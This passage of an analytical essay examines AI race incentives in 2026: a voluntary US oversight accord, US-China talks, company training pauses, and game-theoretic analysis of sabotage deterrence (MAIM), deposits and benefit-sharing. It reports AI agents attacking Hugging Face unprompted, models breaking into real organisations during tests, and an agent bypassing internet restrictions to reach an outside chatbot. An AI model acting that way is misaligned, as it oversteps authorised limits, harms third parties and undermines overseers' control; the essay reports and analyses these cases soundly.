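On 29 September, two weeks after calling the warnings a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It creates no new legal duties, although Trump called it "morally binding".

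Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, during and after training, and to make sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor each check that these controls work, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, and none of its layers limits how fast a company may improve its models.

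The accord is weak evidence that Trump has come to fear AI. He may believe that AI systems can do ordinary damage, such as breaking into computers, but not that they could ever escape control altogether. He also sacrificed little by signing, because the document does not require the United States to give up any of its lead.

The agreement with China involves a little more. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington that month, the two governments announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next meeting was due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' accounts, which match closely except that the Americans call the subject "super intelligence" and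 the Chinese call it AI.

On 10 November, before a further meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). He also said that competition would continue.

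A channel like this makes sense only if both governments think that a serious accident could happen and that the other might misread it. It is some evidence that officials, at least, don't completely dismiss the risk. It doesn't show how much either government would give up to avoid an accident. Trump had said at the September meeting that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

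### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to think that China isn't yet bent on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. At least in public, China also isn't obviously talking or acting as if it wants to get there before the United States. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and Rendall and colleagues compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat.

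They are arguing against a race, and public evidence can't rule out a secret programme. It is also hard to know whether China seems unhurried because it fears superintelligence or because it doesn't expect superintelligence to arrive. Rendall and colleagues themselves think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while nobody has experienced it. If Beijing is unhurried for that reason, an impressive American breakthrough could change its mind.

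Beijing's official statements put human control first. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. These statements are some evidence that Beijing would not accept catastrophe, since a government that wanted to keep its options open could have stayed silent. But neither requires China to slow down, and the second covers only nuclear decisions, a narrower danger than an AI system nobody can stop.

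The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Beijing has grounds for suspicion in what Amodei has written. In September he wrote that coordinated pacing could buy time without sacrificing America's lead, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) he proposed both coordinating with China and "holding the line on export controls". From Beijing's side, accepting would mean agreeing to stay behind. A leader who feared losing control of AI as much as Amodei does could still refuse those terms, so the hostile response doesn't show that Beijing dismisses the danger.

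There is less evidence about other countries. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2025 that only the United States and China had competitive AI, so few other governments are in a position to gamble with it. Rendall and colleagues expect some developers to gamble because the possible benefits are so large. They cite a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But dismissing a danger is different from accepting it, and such people may be easier to persuade than to frighten.

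### Company heads who believe the warnings

Company heads fit the description of a leader who would accept catastrophe to win better than presidents do, because several of them say the danger is real and keep building. At a conference in September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things would go really badly with AI at 25 percent. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has given figures between 10 and 20 percent for AI going badly wrong. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilization-scale damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely.

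Amodei's 25 percent probably doesn't show that he would accept at least that much risk of disaster to win. If it did, and winning were worth 100 to him and giving way 0, he could value disaster at no worse than −300. He would then think the ruin of civilization at most three times as bad as winning was good, which is hard to believe of someone who warns about it so often.

Suppose Amodei has the comfortable leader's values, with disaster at −900. He would still carry on at a 25 percent risk if he thought it at least two-thirds likely that others would build the same systems at the same risk without him. We therefore can't infer much about his willingness to accept the danger from his estimate of it until we know what he thinks would happen if his company stopped.

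Amodei's writing supports the second reading more than the first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both say that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing powerful AI before authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei says that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. The benefits he describes therefore go beyond beating a rival, and most of them would be lost if everyone stopped.

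Tan's saviour premium, the extra reason to hurry that comes from believing one's own AI is safer, doesn't describe Amodei exactly either. In the November essay he denies that his strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He hopes that careful companies will attract better staff and customers, so that others copy them. But he does make the saviour's argument about governments, saying that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

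He also objects to asking what odds someone would accept. He writes that people used to imagine AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, but that the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. This is a clear denial of wanting catastrophe, though Anthropic itself would judge whether safe AI was impossible.

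Continuing to build is much less of a gamble than Amodei's 25 percent suggests if he is right that builders can make the danger very small. If he is wrong, he may be overrating his control over events, as Pauly and McDermott found political leaders do. An outsider can't easily tell which is true, since Amodei would keep building carefully in either case.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei's January essay essentially affirmed his commitment to racing by saying that others would go ahead regardless. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. A slowdown that everyone observed could protect that lead, which is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules. That is Karpf's main point, but it doesn't show that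 Amodei is insincere, because a leader who feared catastrophe and one who wanted to keep his market share could both propose a slowdown.

Altman said that he agreed with pacing and that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Musk posted that "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies might withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk therefore seems to believe in the danger but expect others to keep going, a combination that makes stopping alone look pointless. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI has meanwhile raised $20 billion to speed up its work. Raising that money is consistent with believing that the race will happen anyway, but also with simply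 wanting to win it.

Huang is one of the disbelievers. According to The Straits Times, he has dismissed the dangers of AI as overblown. His company sells the chips that all sides need, and this financial interest may have influenced his opinion, but none of his reported statements suggest that he would accept a disaster he thought likely.

### When companies stopped

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which was making progress much faster. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test without being told to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two for safety research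 could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed giving companies time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, without halting training.

By then both companies had stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares its newest models for release, and says its largest planned run of a similar kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into real organizations during badly configured tests.

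OpenAI soon had to stop again after an agent in training got past its internet restrictions on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then paused other training of its most capable models and any work in which they used tools. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that OpenAI dropped the October release of a new model, which hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

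These pauses are better evidence than anything the company heads have said, because the companies lost time and money by pausing. Someone who cared only about winning wouldn't have held back a finished product during a race. WYSO also reports that Altman would delay taking OpenAI public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission, though this is his own account.

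Sacks offered the less flattering explanation that a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous legal claims. He may be partly right, but fear of lawsuits also restrains a company. It would be evidence of recklessness only if the company stopped being careful once it thought it could avoid liability.

The pauses also seem to contradict Tan's bleakest case, in which nobody holds back while a rival presses on. Both companies held back, at least for a few weeks, probably in part because the danger came from their own systems. When a company's agents are breaking into other people's computers, stopping them makes everyone safer whatever its competitors do. A company that permanently gave up building advanced AI couldn't be sure that doing so would make everyone safer.

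The pauses show that Altman and Amodei will give up something when the danger is concrete and their own company is causing it, but not what either would do if stopping meant losing the lead permanently or if someone else's system were about to escape.

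## Does threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project work on a leader who accepts risk?

A government that fears a rival's AI project, and doubts that the rival will stop voluntarily, can threaten to sabotage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made this threat central to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on national security. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They hope no state will bid for AI dominance, because each can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

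Threatening sabotage has some advantages over relying on the danger of losing control of AI. A leader can end the danger of a war over his project by giving it up, but the danger of losing control may remain if his rival continues. And a leader who calls warnings about runaway AI a hoax, as Trump has, still understands the danger of a missile strike.

### What would trigger sabotage, and how far it would go

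Hendrycks and his co-authors think that a rival's superintelligence threatens other states because the rival could either lose control of it, endangering everyone, or keep control and dictate terms. They therefore expect states to act before such a system exists, against any project that could upset the balance of power. Their main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without people. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguish this from current research, in which AI assists people. They regard a recursion as the most likely route to a sudden, unassailable lead, and also as a likely way to lose control.

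A state could escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development, gives two reasons for this gradual approach. The rival gets a chance to back down, and the saboteur can find out whether a mild measure is enough.

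Hendrycks and Khoja expect something like MAIM to happen whether or not anyone adopts it as policy. They argue that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low. Large AI projects are also easy targets for now. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too big and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

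In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney couldn't tell whether MAIM was a forecast or a recommendation. A defender of MAIM replied in a comment that it is both, because AI projects happen to be vulnerable, which makes deterrence attractive, and states should keep them vulnerable. This takes deliberate steps, such as telling rivals what would provoke sabotage, allowing inspections, and not armouring one's own data centres.

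MIRI asks why nobody has yet seen threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, aimed at stopping AI progress. Covert sabotage could have happened without the public knowing. But if governments have made no clear threats, there is no track record by which to judge the method, and the arguments for and against it rest on reasoning, analogy and a few exercises.

### Stopping the project and risking a war

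MAIM combines deterrence by denial with a threat that leaves something to chance. Denial may deter a leader from starting a project that he expects to lose. The threat is that an attack on a data centre could lead to a war that neither side wants.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend MAIM mainly as deterrence by denial. They describe it as preemption rather than retaliation, and say that it can deter even if the victim never learns who sabotaged him. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an earlier TIME article by the people who proposed MAIM, was more aggressive, saying that Washington must make clear that a rival's destabilizing project would provoke retaliation. But sabotage risks war under either description. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

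To see how the two parts work on a risk-acceptant leader, take the cornered leader again. He values winning at 100, giving way at −800 and disaster, which here means war, at −900. Suppose that an attempt to sabotage his project carries a 20 percent risk of war. If war doesn't follow, the sabotage stops the project with probability s. If a stopped project leaves him no worse off than restraint would have done, trying is worth

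0.2 × (−900) + 0.8 × (100(1 − s) − 800s) = −100 − 720s

Restraint is worth −800, so he will try until s reaches 97 percent.

A failed attempt may leave him worse off than restraint, for example if the saboteur also attacks other targets. If failure lowers his payoff by a further 200, he will try as long as the chance of sabotage is below 80 percent. That penalty is very harsh because it makes a failed project worse for him than war. If failure were only as bad as war, he would try as long as the chance was below 88 percent.

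The table compares him with three leaders from earlier sections. Each entry is how likely sabotage must be to work before that leader gives up.

| Leader | No risk of war | 20 percent risk of war | No risk of war, failure costs 200 more | 20 percent risk of war, failure costs 200 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable (100, 0, −900) | Tries unless certain to fail | Never tries | 33% | Never tries |
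| Cornered (100, −800, −900) | Tries unless certain to fail | 97% | 82% | 80% |
| Thinks disaster little worse than losing (100, 0, −11) | Tries unless certain to fail | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Prefers disaster to giving way (100, 0, 50) | Tries unless certain to fail | Tries even if certain to fail | 33% | 38% |

The risk of war is enough to stop the comfortable leader, even if the sabotage itself would never work. That risk hardly affects the cornered leader or the one who isn't much afraid of war, and it slightly emboldens the leader who prefers disaster to giving way.

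Denial can stop a project even if its owner isn't afraid, but it may not stop him from trying. Suppose sabotage works 90 percent of the time. If the cornered leader goes ahead, there is a 20 percent chance of war, a 72 percent chance that the sabotage stops him and an 8 percent chance that he gets AI dominance. The saboteur could call that a success, but deterring the leader would have avoided the 20 percent risk of war.

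MIRI notes that states, like people, are often averse to risk, so a high chance of wasting a huge investment might deter them. That helps most against leaders who had little reason to race. If a project costs 20 whether or not it succeeds, and sabotage carries no risk of war, the comfortable leader gives up once the chance of sabotage reaches 80 percent, while the cornered leader holds out until it reaches 98 percent.

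### Losing a project you would otherwise have given up

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, raised this problem soon after the MAIM paper came out. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they say that halting an AI programme leaves a state essentially as badly off as a MAIM attack would, because it loses the programme either way. The 97 percent in the example comes from this assumption. They are right about denial, but they leave out the risk of war, which would deter a comfortable leader.

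MIRI doubts that sabotage would make a state lose its AI programme. Developers track a model's training closely, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises about AI, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. MIRI's author hadn't seen even physical attacks halt AI development in any game. He admits that the sample is small, and players' assumptions about what sabotage can do will have shaped the results.

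*Against racing to AGI* gives a further reason to expect that sabotage would only delay a rival's project. Destroying data centres wouldn't stop improvements in algorithms and chips, which don't depend on any particular data centre. Over time, a state would need less hardware in one place to reach the same point.

Delay can be valuable, and Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. But a leader whose project is only delayed can start again. Suppose the cornered leader tries again after every failure, and each attempt still carries a 20 percent risk of war and an 8 percent chance of success. Overall, he then has a 71 percent chance of ending up in a war and a 29 percent chance of winning. He would still prefer those odds to restraint. In practice, the odds for each attempt would change as both sides learned,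 but the example shows why sabotage that works nine times in ten may not bring much peace.

MIRI concludes that MAIM would have to rely on threats against targets unrelated to AI, which are more likely to lead to war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their proposals are useful even against a rival who races at all costs. Escalating step by step would show him that other states are serious. Threatening the riskiest methods in particular would push him toward safer ones. If he protected his project against attack, he would have less to spend on research and would reveal his intentions, which would justify stronger measures.

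The point about safer methods holds even for a leader who accepts a great deal of risk. If the cornered leader faces 80 percent effective sabotage and a 20 percent risk of war when he attempts a recursion, the attempt is worth −676 to him. He would prefer a slower method that provoked no sabotage, even if it gave him only a 14 percent chance of dominance. The threat can therefore change how he races even when it can't make him stop. But if the slower method also led to dominance, his rivals would eventually want to sabotage it too.

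The claim that protecting a project reveals bad intentions is weaker, because a peaceful state has the same reason to protect its data centres. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr advises the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure to make war less likely. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is bidding for dominance. If 90 percent of rivals bidding for dominance would harden their projects, and 60 percent of other rivals would too, seeing a hardened project raises the government's estimate only to 27 percent.

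Finally, Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected a strong response. They may be right, but the cornered leader isn't pursuing it at all costs. He tries because he expects a terrible outcome if he holds back, and he would stop if he were nearly sure to fail or if the risk of war were above 90 percent.

### A line that nobody can see clearly

A leader can respond to a threat only if he knows roughly what would trigger it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that nuclear deterrence had an obvious trigger, since a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. AI improves by degrees, so a state can approach the forbidden point in steps that each look too small to justify an attack. AI systems already help build their successors, as Amodei pointed out, and it isn't obvious when that help becomes recursive self-improvement.

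MIRI thinks that waiting to act until automated researchers are at work leaves almost no margin for error. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay, warns that a recursion could go too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean days or weeks, and answer that most projections put it at months or years.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM also depends on rivals observing each other's progress, and that this is harder than its proponents admit. They suggested that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line, and it must know that before it can make a believable threat.

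Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague red lines can deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But few governments need to attack the grid, whereas a leader who thinks AI will decide his country's future has a strong reason to find out where the line is. As on Schelling's curved slope, a cautious leader will stay well away from the edge, but a cornered one can take one more small step whenever he thinks an attack is only moderately likely.

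Vagueness also makes a mistaken attack more likely. Mazarr quotes the earlier RAND commentary, which warned that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and that this could create a hair-trigger balance. Hendrycks and Khoja say this would be true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that their paper didn't create the temptation to sabotage, but a declared policy of attacking first could still add to the fear, since each government would have been told to expect an attack. Neither side can show whether the talks and inspections that come with the policy would reduce fear by more than the declaration increased it.

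### Haste and hiding

A leader who expects sabotage can try to finish the project before the attack. The RAND critics argue that a state that reaches superintelligence first could prevent the attack altogether. Their argument assumes that superintelligence would bring usable power very quickly, which Mazarr himself now doubts.

If the leader believes the threat, though, it can make him reckless about safety. Suppose the cornered leader can build his system carefully, with a 5 percent chance of losing control if he finishes, or rush it, with a 25 percent chance. Losing control would be as bad for him as war. If nobody threatens him and he isn't racing anyone, he builds carefully, because that is worth 50 to him and rushing is worth −150.

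Now suppose that sabotage carries a 20 percent risk of war, and would stop the careful project 90 percent of the time but the rushed one only 60 percent. The careful project is now worth −752 and the rushed one −612, so he rushes. The overall chance of losing control rises from 5 to 8 percent, even though sabotage often stops him, and there is now also a risk of war. The same threat would persuade the comfortable leader to abandon a project that he would have built carefully. In this example, an observer who can't tell the two leaders apart doesn't know whether the threat will reduce the danger or increase it.

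Hiding can be worthwhile for the same reason. If the cornered leader can cut the chance of successful sabotage from 90 to 50 percent by spreading or concealing his computers, the value of trying rises from −748 to −460. Wildeford and Delaney expect that advances in distributed computing, or underground sites, might let a state work in relative secrecy. Hendrycks and Khoja say that protecting a project against sabotage would take a lot of time and money, and that the leader would fall behind in the meantime. Their objection is good while training the best models needs enormous data centres, but it gets weaker if less concentrated hardware becomes enough.

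They also compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Iran built one of its enrichment plants inside a mountain, at Fordow, which suggests that a determined government may respond to the danger of attack by building underground. AI projects may not go the same way, since a data centre gives off far more heat than a hall of centrifuges.

Hiding and protecting AI projects would also change what a saboteur could threaten. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, MAIM would rest on missile strikes alone. A government might then risk nuclear war by bombing an ordinary data centre that it wrongly believed held a hidden project. These measures would therefore remove covert sabotage, which can work whether or not a leader is afraid, and leave the threat of missile strikes and war, which frightens a risk-acceptant leader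 least.

Some of the critics would rather have states protect their projects openly. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI and invest in resilience, as with nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. He thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment will offer total dominance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise propose to deter conflict over AI by making the systems behind it harder to disrupt. This is safer than MAIM if Mazarr is right about gradual progress, because there will be no sudden breakthrough worth a war. If he is wrong, the same defences would protect a leader bent on dominance from sabotage.

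### Will the saboteur run the risk?

For the threat to work, the saboteur must fear war less than what the rival is building. Wildeford and Delaney consider this requirement the biggest weakness of MAIM's threats. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. In that case, the United States could deter the sabotage by threatening to retaliate.

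The risk a saboteur will accept depends on what he expects to happen if he does nothing. Suppose he values the present balance at 0, his rival's dominance at −800 and war at −900. Sabotage carries a 20 percent risk of war, and if war does not follow, it works 80 percent of the time. He should act if he thinks the rival has more than a 27 percent chance of achieving dominance if left alone. If sabotage works only 20 percent of the time, he should act only above 63 percent. If the rival's dominance would be no worse than −100, he should never act.

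Hardly anyone in government has such firm beliefs about superintelligence yet. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and don't expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. Governments also regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp what is at stake, and they note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their prediction is plausible, but until officials change their minds, a risk-acceptant leader has good reason to think the threat is a bluff.

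A threat of sabotage is credible only if the leader making it believes that losing the race would mean subjugation. Whatever convinces him of that will probably convince his rival too. MAIM would then set two leaders against each other, each prepared to accept a 90 percent risk of disaster rather than let the other win. The threat is therefore less likely to make the rival back down under the same conditions that make it credible.

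Hendrycks and Khoja say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might go further and prefer an outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. Stealing a model would be a less violent way to prevent dominance, and the defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney counts it as a kind of maiming because it narrows the gap between the states. Theft probably carries less risk of war than an explosion, but it leaves both sides with the dangerous system, so it does not reduce the risk of losing control.

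MAIM is supposed to be mutual, and this is the best answer to the problem of two cornered leaders. The cornered leader values restraint at −800 because he expects his rival to dominate him if he stops. If he believed that the same threat would stop his rival, restraint would mean keeping the present balance, which he might value at 0. His critical risk would then fall to 10 percent, so a 20 percent risk of war would deter him even if sabotage never worked.

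It would be hard to convince such a leader that restraint would be mutual. Both sides' projects would have to stay visible and vulnerable, and the state with the lead would have to give up its chance of winning. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States may not want to do that, and that its politicians may portray any settlement under a Chinese threat as giving in to blackmail. MIRI doubts that either country would be content with a position that might become inferior. Even a perfectly mutual arrangement would do little to sway a leader who wants AI dominance for its own sake and thinks war is hardly worse than losing. He already values restraint at 0, and he would still try for dominance unless the chance of sabotage reached 97 percent.

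## What changes would make a threat work on a leader who accepts catastrophe?

A leader's critical risk, the highest risk of disaster he will accept, is (W − S)/(W − D), where W, S and D are the values he places on winning, giving way and disaster. A threatener could try to change any of them. The cornered leader values winning at 100, giving way at −800 and disaster at −900, so he will accept a risk of up to 90 percent. Making disaster twice as bad for him, at −1,800, would lower that limit to 47 percent. Making it tolerable to give way, by raising that value from −800 to 0, would lower the limit to 10 percent. Disaster would have to be nearly ten times as bad to have the same effect. Halving the value of winning would lower the limit only to 89 percent.

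Making the disaster worse also lowers the risk the threatener will accept. Suppose he has the comfortable leader's values and a limit of 10 percent. If disaster becomes twice as bad for both sides, his limit falls to 5 percent, and the cornered leader will still accept nine times as much risk as he will. The ratio stays the same as long as both sides put the same value on winning and on disaster, because their limits then differ only by how much each would lose by giving way. A worse shared disaster may end the contest sooner, but it doesn't change who gives way first. Making restraint tolerable for the cornered leader, however, lowers his limit to the threatener's.

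The cornered leader is an easy case, though. The table shows how the same changes would affect the other risk-acceptant leaders from earlier sections, and one who prefers disaster to giving way.

| Leader | Accepts now | Disaster twice as bad | Giving way worth 0 | Giving way worth half the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees giving way as subjugation | 90% | 47% | 10% | 5% |
| Has a bunker and fears losing office | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
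| Thinks the risk is a ninth of what it is | 90% | 47% | 90% | 45% |
| Wants an enormous prize | 90% | 82% | 90% | 45% |
| Thinks disaster little worse than losing | 90% | 82% | 90% | 45% |
| Prefers disaster to giving way | Any risk | Not a loss to him | Any risk | Any risk short of certainty |

Reassurance works on the leaders who fear what will happen to them if they give way. It doesn't affect the other four, because giving way was already worth 0 to them. A leader who misjudges the odds needs better information, which would lower the highest risk he will accept to 10 percent. The others would have to be offered a large share of what they want.

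### A penalty that he alone would pay

A private penalty can lower the adversary's limit without lowering the threatener's. If the cornered leader suffers the penalty only when disaster strikes, it must be worth 8,000 to lower his limit to 10 percent. If he suffers it for defying at all, whether or not disaster follows, 800 is enough, because he is certain to suffer it instead of likely to escape it.

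The leader must also be able to end the penalty by complying. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), cites Andrew Miller's research on the International Criminal Court, which cannot enforce its own indictments. After an indictment, armed groups linked to the accused attacked civilians much less often, but attacks returned to their earlier level when the court didn't lift the indictment. Pauly thinks the accused behaved better because they believed doing so would end the charges.

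Tan proposes a private penalty for AI. A regulator would make a state or company post a large sum before deploying AGI, through a catastrophe bond or an account with an independent custodian. The depositor would get the money back after a safe deployment and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Since the follower doesn't pay, the penalty doesn't cancel out as the shared disaster does in his main model.

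In the earlier example, deployment costs 1, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a disaster costs each state 100. Tan wants deployment to wait until the two states together would break even, which happens when the prize reaches about 51. To achieve this, he finds that the liability must be twice the cost of disaster to one state, or 200 here. A liability of 50 would still help, raising the prize at which a state deploys from 1.25 to 13.75.

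Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks liability is best suited to disasters that people would survive. But the figure of 200 comes from an equation in which the owner pays the liability only if the AI proves unsafe, which has a one-in-five chance. In his text, the owner forfeits the money for deploying without a certificate, whatever happens next. Under that rule, a deposit of 40 delays deployment just as long.

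The rule in the text would also restrain a leader who dismisses the danger. If he thinks his AI is 99 percent safe, a liability of 200 that he pays only if it fails makes him wait until the prize reaches 3, while the certain loss of a 40 deposit makes him wait until it reaches 41.

A government could impose this on companies in its own territory. It is much harder between states because, as Kapelko (2026) objects in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Tan's remedies need an authority with coercive power and no global sovereign exists. With a deposit, nobody has to trust the winner to pay afterwards, but the custodian would have to stand up to a state about to become dominant.

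The forfeit wouldn't stop the cornered leader. To him, subjugation is eight-ninths as bad as disaster, a loss of about 89 if disaster is 100. If he is sure that his rival will deploy when he waits, he expects to lose 71 through subjugation by waiting, so he would deploy and forfeit 40 even if he won no prize. Tan acknowledges the problem, calling the forfeit "a rational price to pay for total strategic dominance".

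### A guaranteed share of the prize

Tan's other remedy is a treaty that makes the winner share the benefits, based on a 2020 proposal called the windfall clause. If s is the share promised to the follower, a state deploys once the prize reaches I/((1 − 2s)π), as in his main model. With I = 1 and π = 0.8, that reaches Tan's target of 51.25 when 1 − 2s = 1/41, so s is 20/41, or about 49 percent. His own formula gives the same answer:

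s* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D) = 20/41

Kapelko also arrives at 20/41, but from a different condition, that a state shouldn't deploy when it expects to lose by doing so. The two conditions give the same result because each state exactly breaks even at this share and this prize.

Smaller shares have little effect. Promising 40 percent raises the prize at which a state deploys to only 6.25, and promising 45 percent raises it to 12.5. Sharing works better if the rival might hold back. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, where states can pause, the smaller the winner's advantage, the less severe a catastrophe has to be for a mutual pause to become stable.

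The promise is hard to believe because the winner could refuse to share the prize. If each state means to keep its own promise but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival won't, the prize at which it deploys falls from 51 to 17. At 50 percent, it falls below 5. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that the credibility of such promises depends on power and a reputation for restraint. Pauly finds that stronger states have more trouble convincing others that they won't use their strength, and the winner in Tan's model would be stronger than any state has ever been.

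One change would be for the rivals to hand over part of the prize, or control of it, before anyone wins. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes proposals for states to hold keys to each other's AI hardware, so that any of them could stop the others' development. Each state would have to give up that control while the outcome was still in doubt, and a state with a clear lead has little reason to do so. Finke assumes that the keys won't exist.

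Knowledge is easier to hand over, and the recipient keeps it whoever wins. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods of making AI safe, as the United States offered the Soviet Union technology for preventing the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. If Washington thinks its own AI is 80 percent likely to be safe and China's 70 percent, and assigns disaster a value of −100, the difference in safety adds 10 to the value of going first. Sharing enough knowledge to close the gap removes that incentive. But sharing won't slow a leader who wants the prize, because a safer AI is slightly more attractive to deploy.

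Kapelko proposes a voluntary scheme to pay for more safety research. An intermediary would pair AI laboratories that could gain by sharing data or computing power, charge a fee on each deal and spend the money on safety. Laboratories that bypassed the intermediary would lose access to later deals. Kapelko proves that the research would eventually eliminate Tan's suicide region, the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss, provided the money doesn't also speed up AI. But the proof assumes that the loser gets some share of the prize. If the loser gets 10 percent, the region disappears only when the risk of disaster falls to about 0.1 percent. If the loser gets nothing, the region remains as long as there is any risk.

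A share of the benefits would satisfy a leader who wants AI for the wealth it would bring. It would do less for the cornered leader if he got half the money but still had to take orders. It would do nothing for a leader who wants to dominate others, because he can't share dominance with them.

### A danger that stops when he stops

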